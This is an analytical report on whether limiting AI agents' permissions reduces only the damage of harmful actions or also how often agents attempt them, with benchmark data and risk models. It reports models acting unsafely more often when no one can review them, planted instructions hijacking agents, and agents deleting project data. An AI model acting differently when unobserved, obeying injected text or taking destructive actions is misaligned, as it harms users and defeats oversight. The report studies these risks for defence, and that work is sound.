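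Shang, Androna and colleagues (2026), in *AURA-Eval*, tested something close to this. They took 157 recorded agent sessions, cut each one off at a risky decision, and had a model produce the next action. They then changed one feature of the situation at a time, such as how many people the action would affect or whether anyone could review it first, while keeping the rest as similar as possible. This gave 1,249 test items, which they ran on 20 models. Three of the tested models, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, also judged whether each action was safe. (In checks of this method, a panel of five judges agreed with people on 66 of 84 safety labels, and replacing the judge made by a tested model's own developer changed that model's share of safe verdicts by at most two percentage points.)

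For nine of the models, they counted the cases in which the model had acted safely in the original and unsafely after the change:

| Model | Prior review removed | More people or systems affected |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2 of 10 | 1 of 13 |
| GLM-5.1 | 3 of 11 | 0 of 9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 4 of 10 | 3 of 12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7 of 13 | 3 of 11 |
| RealSafe-R1 32B | 5 of 12 | 2 of 14 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 32B | 5 of 7 | 1 of 6 |
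| STAIR-Llama3-8B | 6 of 8 | 0 of 2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5 of 6 | 2 of 5 |
| Qwen3 32B | 8 of 9 | 2 of 6 |
| All nine | 45 of 86 | 14 of 78 |

The four strongest models (the first four in the table) switched in 16 of 44 cases when review was removed, and the other five switched in 29 of 42. Some of these switches are probably noise. Only cases that started out safe were counted, so any random variation in a model's answers could only make the results worse. But chance should affect both columns about equally, and the overall rate was 52% without review, compared with 18% when the action affected more people or systems.

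One example shows why the result is hard to interpret. A user wants to send a file of customers' names, emails and phone numbers to a marketing agency. In the original, the user asks the agent to check the file for sensitive data first, and eight of the nine models act safely. In the altered version, the user approves the sharing of "standard marketing contact info" in advance and then becomes unavailable, and all nine send the file. The user is no longer there to review the action but also appears to have consented to it, and either change could explain why the models went ahead.

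Even so, this is the best evidence that widening permissions can make an agent attempt harmful actions more often. It applies only when the agent can tell that nobody will review its actions, because otherwise it has no reason to behave differently.

Reversibility bears most directly on severity. An agent that took more care with irreversible actions would partly offset the danger of wide permissions. The 112 items that varied reversibility had a lower average unsafe rate than the 60% for missing review and the 57% for larger scale. But Shang and colleagues break down the switches from safe to unsafe only for review and scale, so their results don't settle whether agents become more careful when an action can't be undone.

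Another benchmark offers a little evidence that agents are more cautious when an action could do more damage. Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools*, planted malicious instructions in the material that agents read. When agents planned their work in advance, attacks that aimed to disrupt infrastructure succeeded 74% of the time on average across four models, compared with 84% for attacks that tampered with a user's workspace. The models often asked for confirmation of the more dangerous requests because the damage would be irreversible.

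### Too little access

Narrow permissions can also leave an agent with too little information. This happened at the organization whose year of deployments Jarmak cites, where broad permissions also let small mistakes have large consequences. Jarmak therefore proposes designing read and write access separately. An agent investigating a failed release can read the deployment settings, the logs and the running version, but cannot change any of them. If it concludes that the release should be rolled back, it submits a proposal naming the service and the target version, and a person or a separate system authorizes that one operation. If the organization's account is right, the agent's proposals would get worse if it lost read access, but not if it lost write access.

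Shang and colleagues found that five leading models acted unsafely in 5% to 7% of cases when the agent had a safe way to do what the user asked, and in 27% to 40% when it had none. Restricting permissions might have a similar effect if it blocks the safe way to reach a legitimate goal. For example, if the shop's agent needs a list of recent orders and the shop blocks the read-only report that contains it, the agent may query the production database directly. The comparison is loose because in the benchmark's cases without a safe option, the request itself was dangerous, whereas here the restriction would create the danger.

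### Approval by reflex

Permissions also affect people. A narrow setup usually produces more approval prompts, and people pay less attention to each prompt as the number grows.

Overall approval rates, such as the 93% that Anthropic first reported for Claude Code and the later 97%, can't show how many dangerous commands users approve. Anthropic therefore paid 1,053 testers to do coding work and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were in an evaluation but not what it measured. Only 143 (13.6%) refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

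The testers worked in a test environment and had no code of their own to lose, so developers may do better than 13.6% in their own projects. The decline over a session is more informative because everyone worked in the same setting, although the testers who saw 50 prompts may have differed from those who saw few. Anthropic also had an interest in the outcome because it was about to replace manual approval with its own classifier, which blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands.

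If these figures apply to the shop, a setup that asks for approval ten times a day may catch a bad command more often than one that asks sixty times. Jarmak similarly warns that a stream of nearly identical requests trains reviewers to approve by reflex. Prompts can also give reviewers too little information to judge a request, and Zhong and colleagues found such prompts among the causes in 31 reports. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine but doesn't show what the script will do.

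Reflexive approval of permission prompts weakens the protection that permissions give, but it doesn't change how often the agent goes wrong. The agent has already issued the command by the time a prompt appears, and approval only allows the command to run. Reflexive approval is therefore compatible with the claim that permissions change only severity, although it is often raised as an objection.

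People also respond to frequent prompts by getting rid of them. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. Such rules are often very broad: 5% allowed every shell command, and another 43% allowed interpreters such as Python, which can do almost anything the shell can. Zhong and colleagues list automatic approval among the causes in 80 reports. They also describe users who turned off the sandbox after it repeatedly blocked legitimate work. One Cursor user turned off deletion protection so that the agent could clean up duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

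A strict policy can therefore become loose within weeks. Grouping users by their starting permissions would hide this change, and the results might make strict permissions seem to do little good.

### More delegation and less review

People sometimes take more risks when a safeguard makes them feel protected, a pattern known as risk compensation. A developer who trusts a sandbox might give the agent harder jobs, write vaguer instructions or stop watching it. That would change the task and the context, which are sources of wrong actions under the argument's own premises.

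Vendors present more delegation as a benefit. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* notes that users can't start a large task and walk away when the harness asks about every write and command, but that they could once the classifier took over most approvals. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer who usually keeps three or four sessions going in parallel and checks in when he needs to. But when work touches other teams, such as reviews of colleagues' code, he approves each item himself, so he pays more attention where a mistake would affect other people.

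Anthropic found that users at business customers that adopted auto mode ship about 25% more pull requests (proposed code changes). That may be because the most productive teams adopted it first, and the figure measures output, not errors. All of this evidence also concerns an automatic reviewer, not a sandbox, so it makes risk compensation plausible but doesn't show that sandboxes cause it.

Longer sessions would raise some error rates even if the agent never changed. Suppose each call has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being a harmful mistake, independently of the others. A session of $k$ calls then contains at least one such mistake with probability

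$$1 - (1 - 0.0001)^k,$$

which is 0.5% for 50 calls and 4.9% for 500. If a sandbox encourages the shop to let its agent run ten times as long, attempts per session go up almost tenfold while attempts per call stay the same. Whether permissions "changed the error rate" depends on which of these someone counts.

One set of usage data seems to contradict the worry about reduced review. Anthropic's safety systems flag some sessions for inspection, and a model graded a sample of these from May and June 2026. Anthropic reports that serious harm the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and in 2.4% of those in auto mode. But the users of the two modes may have had different tasks and habits, and the systems may flag the two kinds of session for different reasons. The grades also depend on harm done, not harm attempted, so a good automatic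 reviewer would produce this result even if the agents in auto mode attempted more of it.

### Whether wide access attracts attacks

An agent with permission to read web pages or public bug reports will encounter more planted instructions, even if attackers do nothing new. If it follows some of them, it will attempt harmful actions more often. Permission to write or delete, by contrast, mostly affects what a successful attack can do.

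It is harder to say whether attackers seek out agents with wide access. They have reason to, because an agent with a production password is more useful to them than one without. Zhong and colleagues mention recent attacks that targeted coding agents through compromised dependencies, the outside software packages that a project relies on. But someone who plants instructions in a public package usually can't tell what permissions any particular reader's agent has. Such attackers probably respond to a product's popularity and to what its users typically allow. If so, one shop that narrows its agent's access will face about as many attacks as before, although attacks might become less worthwhile if most shops did the same. An attacker who targets a particular company, however, may well choose it for its access.

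The available experiments measure how often attacks succeed, not how many attackers try. In the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, agents used 122 real tools for managing cloud services, databases and personal data. Planted instructions succeeded in 90.55% of cases when the agent chose each step as it went, and in 79.05% when it made a plan first. The researchers supplied the attacks, and they didn't compare agents with different levels of access.

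Anthropic commissioned a test that compares two permission modes for a single model. Trajectory Labs, an outside evaluator, ran 72 attacks ten times each. The attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex succeeded in 19.03% of runs with full access and 5.83% with automatic review. An attack counted as a success if it would have caused irreversible harm outside the test. The success rates therefore measure the effects of the model's calls, and the whole difference could come from the reviewer blocking bad calls after the model had issued them.

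### The claim that survives

A narrower version of the severity-only claim holds up well. It applies when the model, task, instructions and list of tools stay the same, and a system outside the model blocks certain writes and deletions that ordinary work rarely needs. About the same share of sessions should then include a harmful attempt, but fewer attempts should take effect and the worst ones should do less damage.

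This applies to several of the most valuable restrictions, such as keeping the shop's agent from deleting backups or dropping production tables. It also fits the PocketOS case, where, according to Crane, the agent decided on deletion before it found the token. It assumes that people don't respond to the restriction by giving the agent different work.

Other changes to permissions can also affect the frequency of attempts, sometimes in an unexpected direction. Removing a dangerous tool from the agent's list or limiting how much untrusted material it reads should reduce attempts. In these cases, Saltzer and Schroeder were probably right to expect fewer privileges to lead to fewer improper uses. But attempts may increase if the agent can't see information it needs, if its harmless calls are repeatedly refused, or if human review is removed and the agent can tell.

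### The missing experiment

To test the claim directly, researchers would give the same tasks to the same models, vary only the permissions, and log every attempt in every condition. They would need at least four conditions:

| Condition | What the agent receives | What it would test |
|---|---|---|
| Wide | All tools, with every call allowed | The baseline attempt rate |
| Narrow, unannounced | The same tools, but the server refuses some calls | Whether refusals change later choices |
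| Narrow, announced | The same refusals, described in the instructions | Whether knowing the limits changes choices |
| Narrow, tools removed | A shorter list of tools | Whether a smaller menu reduces attempts |

The log would have to record each call before any system refused it. People who didn't know which permissions the agent had would label each call by what it would have done with wide permissions, so a blocked deletion and a completed one would count equally. Each session would count once, however often the agent retried, and the researchers would separately report attempts that came after a refusal. The experiment would have to use a convincing copy of the production system, since nobody should test wide permissions on real customer records.

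Testing this on ordinary tasks would take many sessions. If one session in 200 contains an attempt and a change in permissions raises that rate by half, researchers would need about 15,600 sessions in each condition for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If they planted enough hazards to raise the starting rate to 25%, they would need only about 210 sessions per condition to detect the same relative increase. This helps explain why benchmarks rely on planted hazards, but the results might not hold for everyday mistakes.

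For the unannounced refusals, the researchers could use less computation by running each session once with wide permissions and saving its state at the first call that the narrow permissions would refuse. The two conditions are identical until that call is answered. If the session contains an attempt up to and including that call, it counts as an attempt under both conditions and needs no second run. Otherwise, the researchers would resume the session from the saved state with the call refused.

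Yu and colleagues could answer a small part of the question from their existing runs by reporting attempts separately for the blocked and unblocked conditions.

The effect on people needs a separate experiment. Researchers could randomly assign developers to work with or without a sandbox for several weeks, then compare which tasks they delegate, how long they leave the agent unsupervised, and how often they loosen its settings. Anthropic's study with paid testers measured only whether each person caught one dangerous command, and the testers could not choose to give the agent a bigger task.

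## A risk model that keeps frequency and severity apart

Suppose the shop stops its agent from dropping production tables, but the agent still issues wrong commands about as often as before. The shop has to decide whether the restriction is worth the inconvenience, or whether its money would be better spent on a more reliable model. To compare the two options, it needs to estimate risk using the number of mistakes and the damage each one does as separate inputs.

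### From runs to yearly losses

A run is one task from request to finish. Let $n$ be the number of runs a year and $p$ the probability that a run contains an attempt. If we count at most one attempt per run, the agent makes an average of $np$ attempts a year.

These attempts have different targets. Let $q_i$ be the share aimed at resource $i$, such as the staging database, so that the shares add up to 1. The permission $a_i$ is 1 if the agent can carry out the harmful operation on that resource, and 0 if some system will refuse it. Finally, let $L_i$ be the average cost, after recovery, when such an attempt takes effect. If $S$ is the total loss in a year, its expected value is

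$$E[S] = n\,p \sum_i q_i\, a_i\, L_i.$$

The agent's behavior determines $p$ and the $q_i$, while its effective authority determines the $a_i$. $L_i$ depends on what the resource is worth and how well the shop can restore it. The severity-only claim means that changing an $a_i$ does not change $p$ or any $q_i$.

Insurers and bank regulators have arrived at similar formulas. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a blueprint for insuring agents, multiplies severity by probability by usage. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) adapts the formula banks use to estimate loan losses, which multiplies the probability of default by the share of the loan the bank would lose and by the amount outstanding. For an agent, it multiplies the probability of a harmful action by its severity and by the blast radius. The severity term is lower when the harm is more likely to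 be detected in time and repaired.

They also borrow an idea from banks, which count part of a borrower's unused credit line as exposure because borrowers in trouble tend to draw on it. Similarly, an agent may never use its power to delete backups in normal work, but an attacker could make it do so. The shop should therefore set $a_i$ by what the agent could do, not by what its logs show it doing.

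An average describes a risk poorly when most of the loss comes from rare events, so two more formulas are useful. Let $X_i$ be the cost of a single accident involving resource $i$, which varies around its mean $L_i$. The yearly rate of losses larger than $x$ is

$$\Lambda(x) = n\,p \sum_i q_i\, a_i \Pr(X_i > x).$$

Plotting this against $x$ gives the exceedance curve. The loss-event rate is the height of the curve at the threshold someone chooses for counting a loss. An insurer with a high threshold and a manager with a low one read the same curve at different points.

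The other formula measures how much the total varies from year to year:

$$\operatorname{Var}(S) = n\,p \sum_i q_i\, a_i\, E[X_i^2].$$

If accidents happen independently and at a steady average rate, their number $N$ follows a Poisson distribution. In general, the variance of the sum of $N$ random losses is $E[N]\operatorname{Var}(X) + \operatorname{Var}(N)E[X]^2$, where $X$ is the size of a single loss. A Poisson count has a variance equal to its mean, so this simplifies to $E[N]E[X^2]$. Because the formula squares each loss, a rare but very large one can account for nearly all of the variance.

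### A worked example

All the figures in this example are invented. The shop's agent does 50,000 runs a year, and one run in 5,000 contains an attempt, or ten a year. Most attempts target scratch files, which are temporary and easy to replace.

| Target | Share of attempts | Attempts a year | Loss per accident | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scratch files | 90% | 9 | $200 | $1,800 |
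| Staging | 9% | 0.9 | $5,000 | $4,500 |
| Production | 1% | 0.1 | $2 million | $200,000 |
| Total | 100% | 10 | | $206,300 |

The shop can remove the agent's access to production or pay for a model that makes half as many mistakes. The next table compares these options, assuming that every accident costs exactly the amount shown above and that any accident over $100 counts as a loss event.

| Per year | Now | Production access removed | $p$ halved |
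|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| Loss events | 10 | 9.9 | 5 |
| Losses above $1,000 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Losses above $1 million | 0.1 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Average loss per event | $20,630 | $636 | $20,630 |
| Expected loss | $206,300 | $6,300 | $103,150 |
| Standard deviation | $632,000 | $4,800 | $447,000 |

Removing production access cuts the expected loss by 97%, even though the agent makes as many mistakes as before and the shop has almost as many accidents. To achieve the same reduction through reliability alone, the shop would need a model that goes wrong about once in 164,000 runs.

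The restriction could also backfire by making the agent go wrong more often. With the same mix of targets, attempts would have to rise about 33-fold, from 10 a year to 327, before the expected loss returned to $206,300. The shop would then have an accident nearly every day, but its bad years would still be much milder because the standard deviation of its annual loss would be only about $27,000.

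The two options also affect each other's value. Halving $p$ saves $103,150 a year while production is exposed, but only $3,150 once it isn't. A company that has already closed off production may still want a better model for the quality of its work, but the reduction in accidents would save little.

In about 90% of years, no production accident happens, and the shop loses around $6,300 whether or not the agent has production access. Two shops with very different risks could therefore have similar loss records for years.

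### What a single score leaves out

Organizations often combine frequency and severity into one risk score, such as an expected loss or a color on a chart. Suppose the shop's manager sees the expected loss fall from $206,300 to $6,300. The manager can't tell whether the agent now makes far fewer mistakes or has only lost its access to production. If it has lost access, and someone restores the login for an urgent job, the other $200,000 of expected loss returns the same day. A manager who thought the lower score meant fewer mistakes would be more willing to restore the login.

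If the shop counted incidents instead, removing production access would be a 1% improvement and halving $p$ would be a 50% improvement. The shop would therefore choose to halve $p$, even though that leaves it with sixteen times the expected loss of removing production access.

Averages also hide the difference between a frequent nuisance and a rare catastrophe, as Kaplan and Garrick warned. An expected loss of $206,300 a year could come from about a thousand ruined scratch files annually or from a $2 million loss roughly every ten years. The shop can pay for the scratch files from its ordinary budget, but the $2 million loss might close it.

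A risk score can also change with the unit of time. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) points out that the same harm can look improbable per interaction and probable per year, because the chances accumulate across users and over time. The Act defines risk as a combination of probability and severity, so the choice of unit can change how an AI system is rated. In the shop example, the chance of a production accident is 2 in a million per run, 9.5% over a year and 63% over ten years.

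### Why testing can't rule out a rare disaster

The shop might hope to keep production access and show by testing that the agent is safe enough. Suppose it tests $N$ runs and sees no attempt on production. If the true rate were $\theta$ per run, the chance of such a clean record would be $(1-\theta)^N$, or roughly $e^{-\theta N}$. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably consistent with the result:

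$$\theta_{\max} = \frac{-\ln 0.05}{N} \approx \frac{3}{N}.$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than 2 in a million, the shop needs about 1.5 million clean runs, which is 30 years of its normal work. If there is one attempt on production during those runs, the requirement rises to about 2.4 million. Even then, the shop would only have shown that its yearly risk is no higher than 9.5%. Showing that it is below 1% would take 15 million clean runs.

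The shop could run the tests in parallel on a copy of its systems. But at a dollar a run, 1.5 million runs would cost as much as seven and a half years of expected production losses. The runs would also have to resemble real work, and the shop would have to repeat the tests for each new version of the model.

A denied permission is much easier to check. Jarmak recommends trying a prohibited write with the agent's login, such as dropping a dummy table in production. IMDA recommends the same kind of check before organizations deploy the open-source agent OpenClaw. The result doesn't depend on how often the agent goes wrong, so one attempt is enough.

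But the check covers only one route, and only on the day someone runs it. If a forgotten token also gives access to production, the true value of $a_i$ is still 1. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the shop has overlooked such a route, and that the agent would use it as readily as its ordinary login. The expected loss is then $16,300 instead of $6,300. That is still a large improvement, and searching for stray credentials is more manageable than 1.5 million test runs.

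Nagaraj and Lee prove a stronger result about irreversible harm. In their mathematical model, only preventing an action can keep the worst irreversible losses within a strict limit, regardless of spending on detection or recovery. This result depends largely on their assumption that review cannot intercept an irreversible action. A person who must approve a deletion before it runs can sometimes stop it, so the proof doesn't rule out approval steps. It is more convincing about monitoring that raises an alarm after the data has been deleted.

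### Error rates and event trees

Engineers who study nuclear plants have long had to estimate how often operators make mistakes and what happens when they do. Their field, human reliability analysis, handles these two estimates in separate parts of the calculation, which helps show where permissions belong in a risk model.

The Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), developed by Swain and Guttmann, estimates how often people make mistakes. According to *Towards Efficient Certification of Maritime Remote Operation Centers* (2025), it combines a task analysis with error probabilities and "performance-shaping factors", conditions that make mistakes more or less likely. SPAR-H, a simpler method widely used in the US nuclear industry, has eight such factors. *Neural network based human reliability analysis method in production systems* (2022) lists a common set of eight: available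 time, stress, complexity, experience and training, procedures, ergonomics, fitness for duty and work process.

Each factor multiplies a basic error rate $p_0$:

$$p = p_0 \times m_1 \times m_2 \times \dots \times m_k.$$

A multiplier above 1 means more mistakes, and one below 1 means fewer. Some of the factors carry over to agents fairly well, though fitness for duty has no obvious equivalent. An agent can face a complex task or unclear instructions, and badly designed tools are a kind of poor ergonomics.

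An event tree shows what happens after a mistake. It starts with the mistake and branches at each safeguard, depending on whether the safeguard works. Here is one for the shop, in which the $2 million loss turns out to be an average of two quite different outcomes:

```
Wrong command aimed at production (0.1 a year)
|-- login refuses it: no loss
`-- login allows it
    |-- backup works (4 in 5): $500,000, 0.08 a year
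    `-- backup fails (1 in 5): $8 million, 0.02 a year
```

A permission belongs in the event tree if it only affects what happens to a command after the agent issues it. A login that can't drop production tables is one example, and it changes $a_i$ but not $p$. If the shop keeps the login but moves its backups out of the agent's reach, the lower branches change instead, and so does $L_i$.

A permission is a performance-shaping factor if it affects what the agent does next. Removing a dangerous tool from the agent's list should give a multiplier below 1, while hiding information the agent needs may give one above 1.

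Some permissions affect both frequency and severity. Suppose the shop replaces the production login with one that can neither read nor change production data, and the missing information makes the agent go wrong three times as often. The frequency multiplier is 3 and the production branch drops out of the calculation, so the expected loss is $18,900. That is three times what it would be without the side effect, but still less than a tenth of the original $206,300. A separate read-only login would probably be better than either the original login or the one with no access to production data, as long as the data isn't too sensitive for the agent to see.

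The shop also has to avoid counting a permission's effect twice. If it estimates $p$ from accidents that happened while the login was already blocking some commands, the estimate already includes the effect of that blocking, and multiplying by $a_i$ would count it again. The shop should instead count all attempts, including refused ones. Public incident reports can't supply this number, and an industry average wouldn't be much better. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* notes that two systems built on the same model can fail in radically different ways, depending on their guardrails, prompts and surroundings, and that tables of past losses will soon be out of date.

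*A Comprehensive Review of Human Error in Risk-Informed Decision Making* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) still lists scarce data and reliance on expert judgment among the limitations of human reliability analysis. *The Origins of the SPAR-H Method's Performance Shaping Factor Multipliers* was written partly because the method's main documents don't clearly explain where its multipliers come from. So the shop can borrow the structure of these methods, but it would need experiments on agents to get its own numbers.

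### Farmer's curve

In 1967, F. R. Farmer proposed a way to decide where nuclear plants could safely be built. He plotted the frequency of possible accidents against the amount of radioactivity they would release, and drew a line through combinations he considered equally bad. Accidents above the line were unacceptable.

Momal (2014), in *Estimating Farmer's risk aversion*, explains that Farmer drew two versions of this line. On the simpler one, probability times consequence is constant, so an accident ten times as large has to be ten times as rare. The version he actually proposed is steeper. Momal expresses it as

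$$V = p_{\text{acc}}^{\,1-\alpha}\, x,$$

where $V$ is the badness of the risk, $p_{\text{acc}}$ is the probability of the accident, $x$ is its size, and $\alpha$ measures aversion to rare disasters. Farmer's line corresponds to an $\alpha$ of about a third, which means that an accident ten times as large has to be more than thirty times as rare.

If the shop will accept a $5,000 loss once a year, the simple line would allow a $2 million loss once in 400 years, and the steeper one about once in 8,800 years. The agent's rate is once in ten years, so production access fails both tests by a wide margin. Halving $p$ would make it once in twenty years, which also fails. Removing the access would make the accident impossible.

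It's unclear whether the shop should adopt Farmer's degree of caution. Momal asked nuclear safety professionals at IRSN, the French institute where he worked, how much rarer an accident would have to become for its risk to be cut by a factor of two or more. Among those who didn't weigh probability and consequence equally, the answers tended to be even more cautious than Farmer's line. But there were only 37 questionnaires, most people found the questions extremely difficult, and some seem to have applied a simple formula.

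Checking each accident separately can also hide the total risk. Suppose the shop splits its production database into ten regional ones, all opened by a single login, and losing any one would still cost $2 million. If each has an accident once in a hundred years, all ten look better on the diagram than the original database did, but the shop still loses $2 million about once in ten years. An exceedance curve shows this because it adds up the frequencies of all accidents that would cost more than a given amount.

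Experts have disagreed about what Farmer's lines represent. Lindell, in *Critical Views on the Application of Some Methods for Evaluating Accident Probabilities*, treats them as boundaries between acceptable and unacceptable risks, and warns against confusing them with probability densities, which show how likely accidents of each size are. Munera and Yadigaroglu (1986) argue that the lines are probability densities, and that the total risk they allow is therefore easy to calculate. The shop can avoid this dispute most simply by setting its limits on the exceedance curve.

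Jamali (2010), in *Use of risk measures in design and licensing of future reactors*, doubts that regulators should use such limits to accept or reject a design, because the numbers look more precise than they are. He adds that risk analysts typically don't treat differences of less than a factor of about ten as meaningful. By that standard, halving $p$ makes no clear difference to the shop's expected loss, but the 33-fold reduction from removing production access does. The comparison between these options can therefore hold even with large errors in the inputs, although nobody should take the $206,300 figure literally.

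### FAIR

Companies that put a price on security risks often use Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR). The Open Group's *Risk Taxonomy (O-RT)*, which defines FAIR's terms, describes risk as the probable frequency and probable magnitude of future loss. The frequency of loss events depends on how often a threat acts against an asset and on the probability that the action succeeds, which FAIR calls vulnerability. Errors also count as threats, so an agent's wrong command is a threat event, and $a_i$ is the vulnerability.

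The Open Group's *Updates to the Open FAIR™ Body of Knowledge, Part 2* (2020) divides controls into those that prevent losses by reducing their frequency and those that mitigate losses by reducing their magnitude. Under this scheme, taking away the production login is prevention. This seems to contradict the claim that permissions affect only severity, not frequency.

The contradiction disappears once we specify which losses we are counting. A FAIR analysis usually concerns one loss scenario. If the scenario is "the agent destroys the production database", removing access reduces the frequency from 0.1 a year to zero, but such an accident would still cost $2 million. If we instead count all the damage the agent might do, the frequency hardly changes, but the average loss falls from $20,630 to $636. The severity-only claim concerns attempts, which stay at ten a year in either case.

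FAIR measures risk from the point of view of whoever bears the loss, so $L_i$ depends on whom the analysis is for. When PocketOS lost its data, the car-rental businesses that used its software had to deal with customers whose bookings had vanished. An analysis done for PocketOS would include this only to the extent that it caused losses for PocketOS, such as refunds or lost contracts. An analysis done for the rental businesses would give a different loss for the same deletion.

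The taxonomy also assumes that its risk factors are independent. This simplifies the calculation but excludes the possibility that a permission changes how often the agent makes mistakes. Wan's *Taming Agentic AI risks with FAIR-CAM* applies a related model to agents that approve consumer credit and suggests looking for decisions that deviate from what the organization wants. The discussion is entirely qualitative, so it doesn't help with estimating $p$ or $a_i$.

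### Singapore's framework

Singapore's framework for agentic AI also treats risk as a function of likelihood and impact, but offers a checklist for assessing it. The table shows all the factors IMDA lists and the parts of the formula each one seems to affect. The last column is an interpretation, since the framework contains no formula.

| Factor | IMDA lists it under | Part of the formula |
|---|---|---|
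| Domain and use case | Impact | $L_i$ |
| Access to sensitive data | Impact | $a_i$ and $L_i$ |
| Scope of actions, including read or write access | Impact | $a_i$ |
| Reversibility | Impact | $L_i$ |
| Access to external systems | Impact and likelihood | $a_i$ and $p$ |
| Autonomy | Likelihood | $p$ |
| Task complexity | Likelihood | $p$ |
| An outside company provides or runs the agent | Likelihood | $p$, and how well the user can estimate it |
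| System complexity | Likelihood | $p$ and $L_i$ |

IMDA added the factors about outside providers and system complexity in the May 2026 version. It lists system complexity under likelihood but notes that interacting components can compound the damage, which would also affect $L_i$.

IMDA lists the scope of an agent's actions only under impact, which fits the claim that scope affects only severity. But IMDA's scope factor includes the number of actions available to the agent, as well as whether it has write access. An agent with a tool that can operate any program on a computer has more ways to go wrong than one with three predefined tools, so scope probably belongs under likelihood too.

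Neither list includes $n$, the number of runs. IMDA says the lists aren't exhaustive, but this is an important omission. An agent that runs 50,000 times a year has a hundred times the expected loss of an identical one that runs 500 times, but both would get the same rating on a checklist without $n$.

The framework is probably more useful than the formula for an organization deciding whether to use an agent at all, because the organization can fill in the checklist without data. The framework is less useful for choosing between controls, because the shop could learn from it that write access and task complexity both matter, but not that one of them accounts for 97% of the expected loss.

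### Losses with no typical size

The worked example assumes that every production accident costs $2 million, but real losses could range from an hour of downtime to the end of the company. Nagaraj and Lee recommend the approach banks use for fraud and system failures, which pose the same difficulty. It models the number of events with a Poisson distribution and the size of each loss with a heavy-tailed one, in which extremely large losses are rare but not negligible. They argue that this suits agents because harmful events are rare and severe, but their figures are illustrative and they haven't fitted the distribution to real losses.

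To see what difference this makes, suppose the cost of a production accident follows

$$\Pr(X > x) = \left(\frac{x_0}{x}\right)^{1.5}, \qquad x \ge x_0 \approx \$667{,}000.$$

The average accident still costs $2 million, so the expected yearly loss is unchanged. But half of all accidents now cost less than $1.06 million, so the shop's first one or two would probably make the risk look smaller than it is. About 1 accident in 164 costs more than $20 million, and these accidents account for 18% of the expected loss. The variance is infinite, so the standard deviations in the earlier table no longer apply.

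In practice the shop can't lose more than everything it has, but that doesn't limit its customers' losses. The exceedance curve remains finite, so the shop could still use it to estimate how often it would lose more than it could survive. The case for removing access becomes stronger, because if $a_i$ is zero, the production term is zero however large the losses might have been. Halving $p$ halves the rate of losses of every size, but the shop still has to estimate the largest ones to know what risk remains.

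### One credential template for many agents

The variance formula also assumes that accidents are independent, which is doubtful when a company sets up all its agents the same way. Suppose it has 20 agents, each working on a separate database, and each login has a 5% chance of mistakenly allowing deletion. On average, one agent has that permission.

If someone configures each login separately, there is a 36% chance that none of them has the mistake, and it is very unlikely that more than a few do. If all 20 logins come from one template, there is a 95% chance that none has the mistake and a 5% chance that all of them do. The expected loss is the same in both cases, but with the template, the company might lose many databases in a short time. In general, if the yearly loss from each of $m$ agents has variance $\sigma^2$ and the correlation between any two is $\rho$, the variance of the total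 is

$$m\sigma^2\,[1 + (m-1)\rho].$$

With no correlation, 20 agents have 20 times the variance of one. With perfect correlation, they have 400 times.

A template also lets the company check the settings once and correct every login at the same time, and one carefully reviewed template may be less likely to contain mistakes than 20 hurried configurations. But the company's risk estimate should still treat the template as a single point of failure.

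Nagaraj and Lee make a similar argument about agents that share an underlying model. A flaw in the model affects all of them, so adding more agents doesn't spread the risk. Sharing both a model and a template is worse than sharing either alone, because the same misleading document could prompt every agent to attempt the same deletion, and every agent's login would allow it.

### Harm from many permitted actions

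The permission $a_i$ applies to one action at a time, so the formula can miss harm that builds up from many permitted actions, as it did with the simulated purchasing agents. *RATION* (Du, Chaudhari et al., 2026) describes an agent that restarts a service repeatedly because of a planted log entry, which keeps the service offline. The formula would make this look harmless because each restart is permitted ($a_i = 1$) and has a small $L_i$.

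The shop can include such cases by treating "restarting the service more than five times in an hour" as a separate harmful operation with its own $q_i$, $a_i$ and $L_i$. This works only for patterns that the shop has thought of.

### When the inputs affect each other

An attack can change several parts of the formula at once. It can make harmful actions more likely, aim them at more valuable targets and make the damage harder to repair. Bankers call this wrong-way risk. In an invented example by Nagaraj and Lee, the true expected loss is 2.1 times the product of the separate averages. In that example, 3% of runs involve an attack, but those runs make up 98% of the worst 1%.

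The shop could make the same error. Suppose that 50 of its 50,000 runs contain planted instructions. In those runs, the agent attempts something harmful one time in 50, and half of those attempts target production. The attacked runs add one attempt a year, and the rate of production accidents rises from 0.1 a year to 0.6. If the shop averaged $q_i$ over all its runs, it would estimate only 0.12, because attacked runs are rare. It should calculate the loss separately for runs with and without an attack and add the results.

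The remaining difficulty is that $p$ and the $q_i$ may depend on the permissions themselves, as some of the experiments on refusals and reviews suggest. The formula can allow for this:

$$E[S] = n\,p(a) \sum_i q_i(a)\, a_i\, L_i,$$

where $a$ stands for the whole set of permissions. The figure of 33-fold then becomes less reassuring, because it assumed that the extra attempts would have the same mix of targets as the old ones, mostly scratch files. An agent that can't reach production might turn to staging instead. Forty extra staging accidents a year, at $5,000 each, would cost $200,000 and cancel the whole benefit of the restriction. That would take only a fivefold increase in attempts, from 10 a year to 50.

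The shop can use its logs to check whether this danger is realistic, even without knowing how its agent responds to refusals. If its tools and instructions stay the same, a restriction can add attempts only in runs where the system first refuses a harmless call. If the shop counts fewer than 40 such runs a year, the restriction reduces the expected loss even if every one ends in an accident in staging.

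## Which part of the risk each permission control changes

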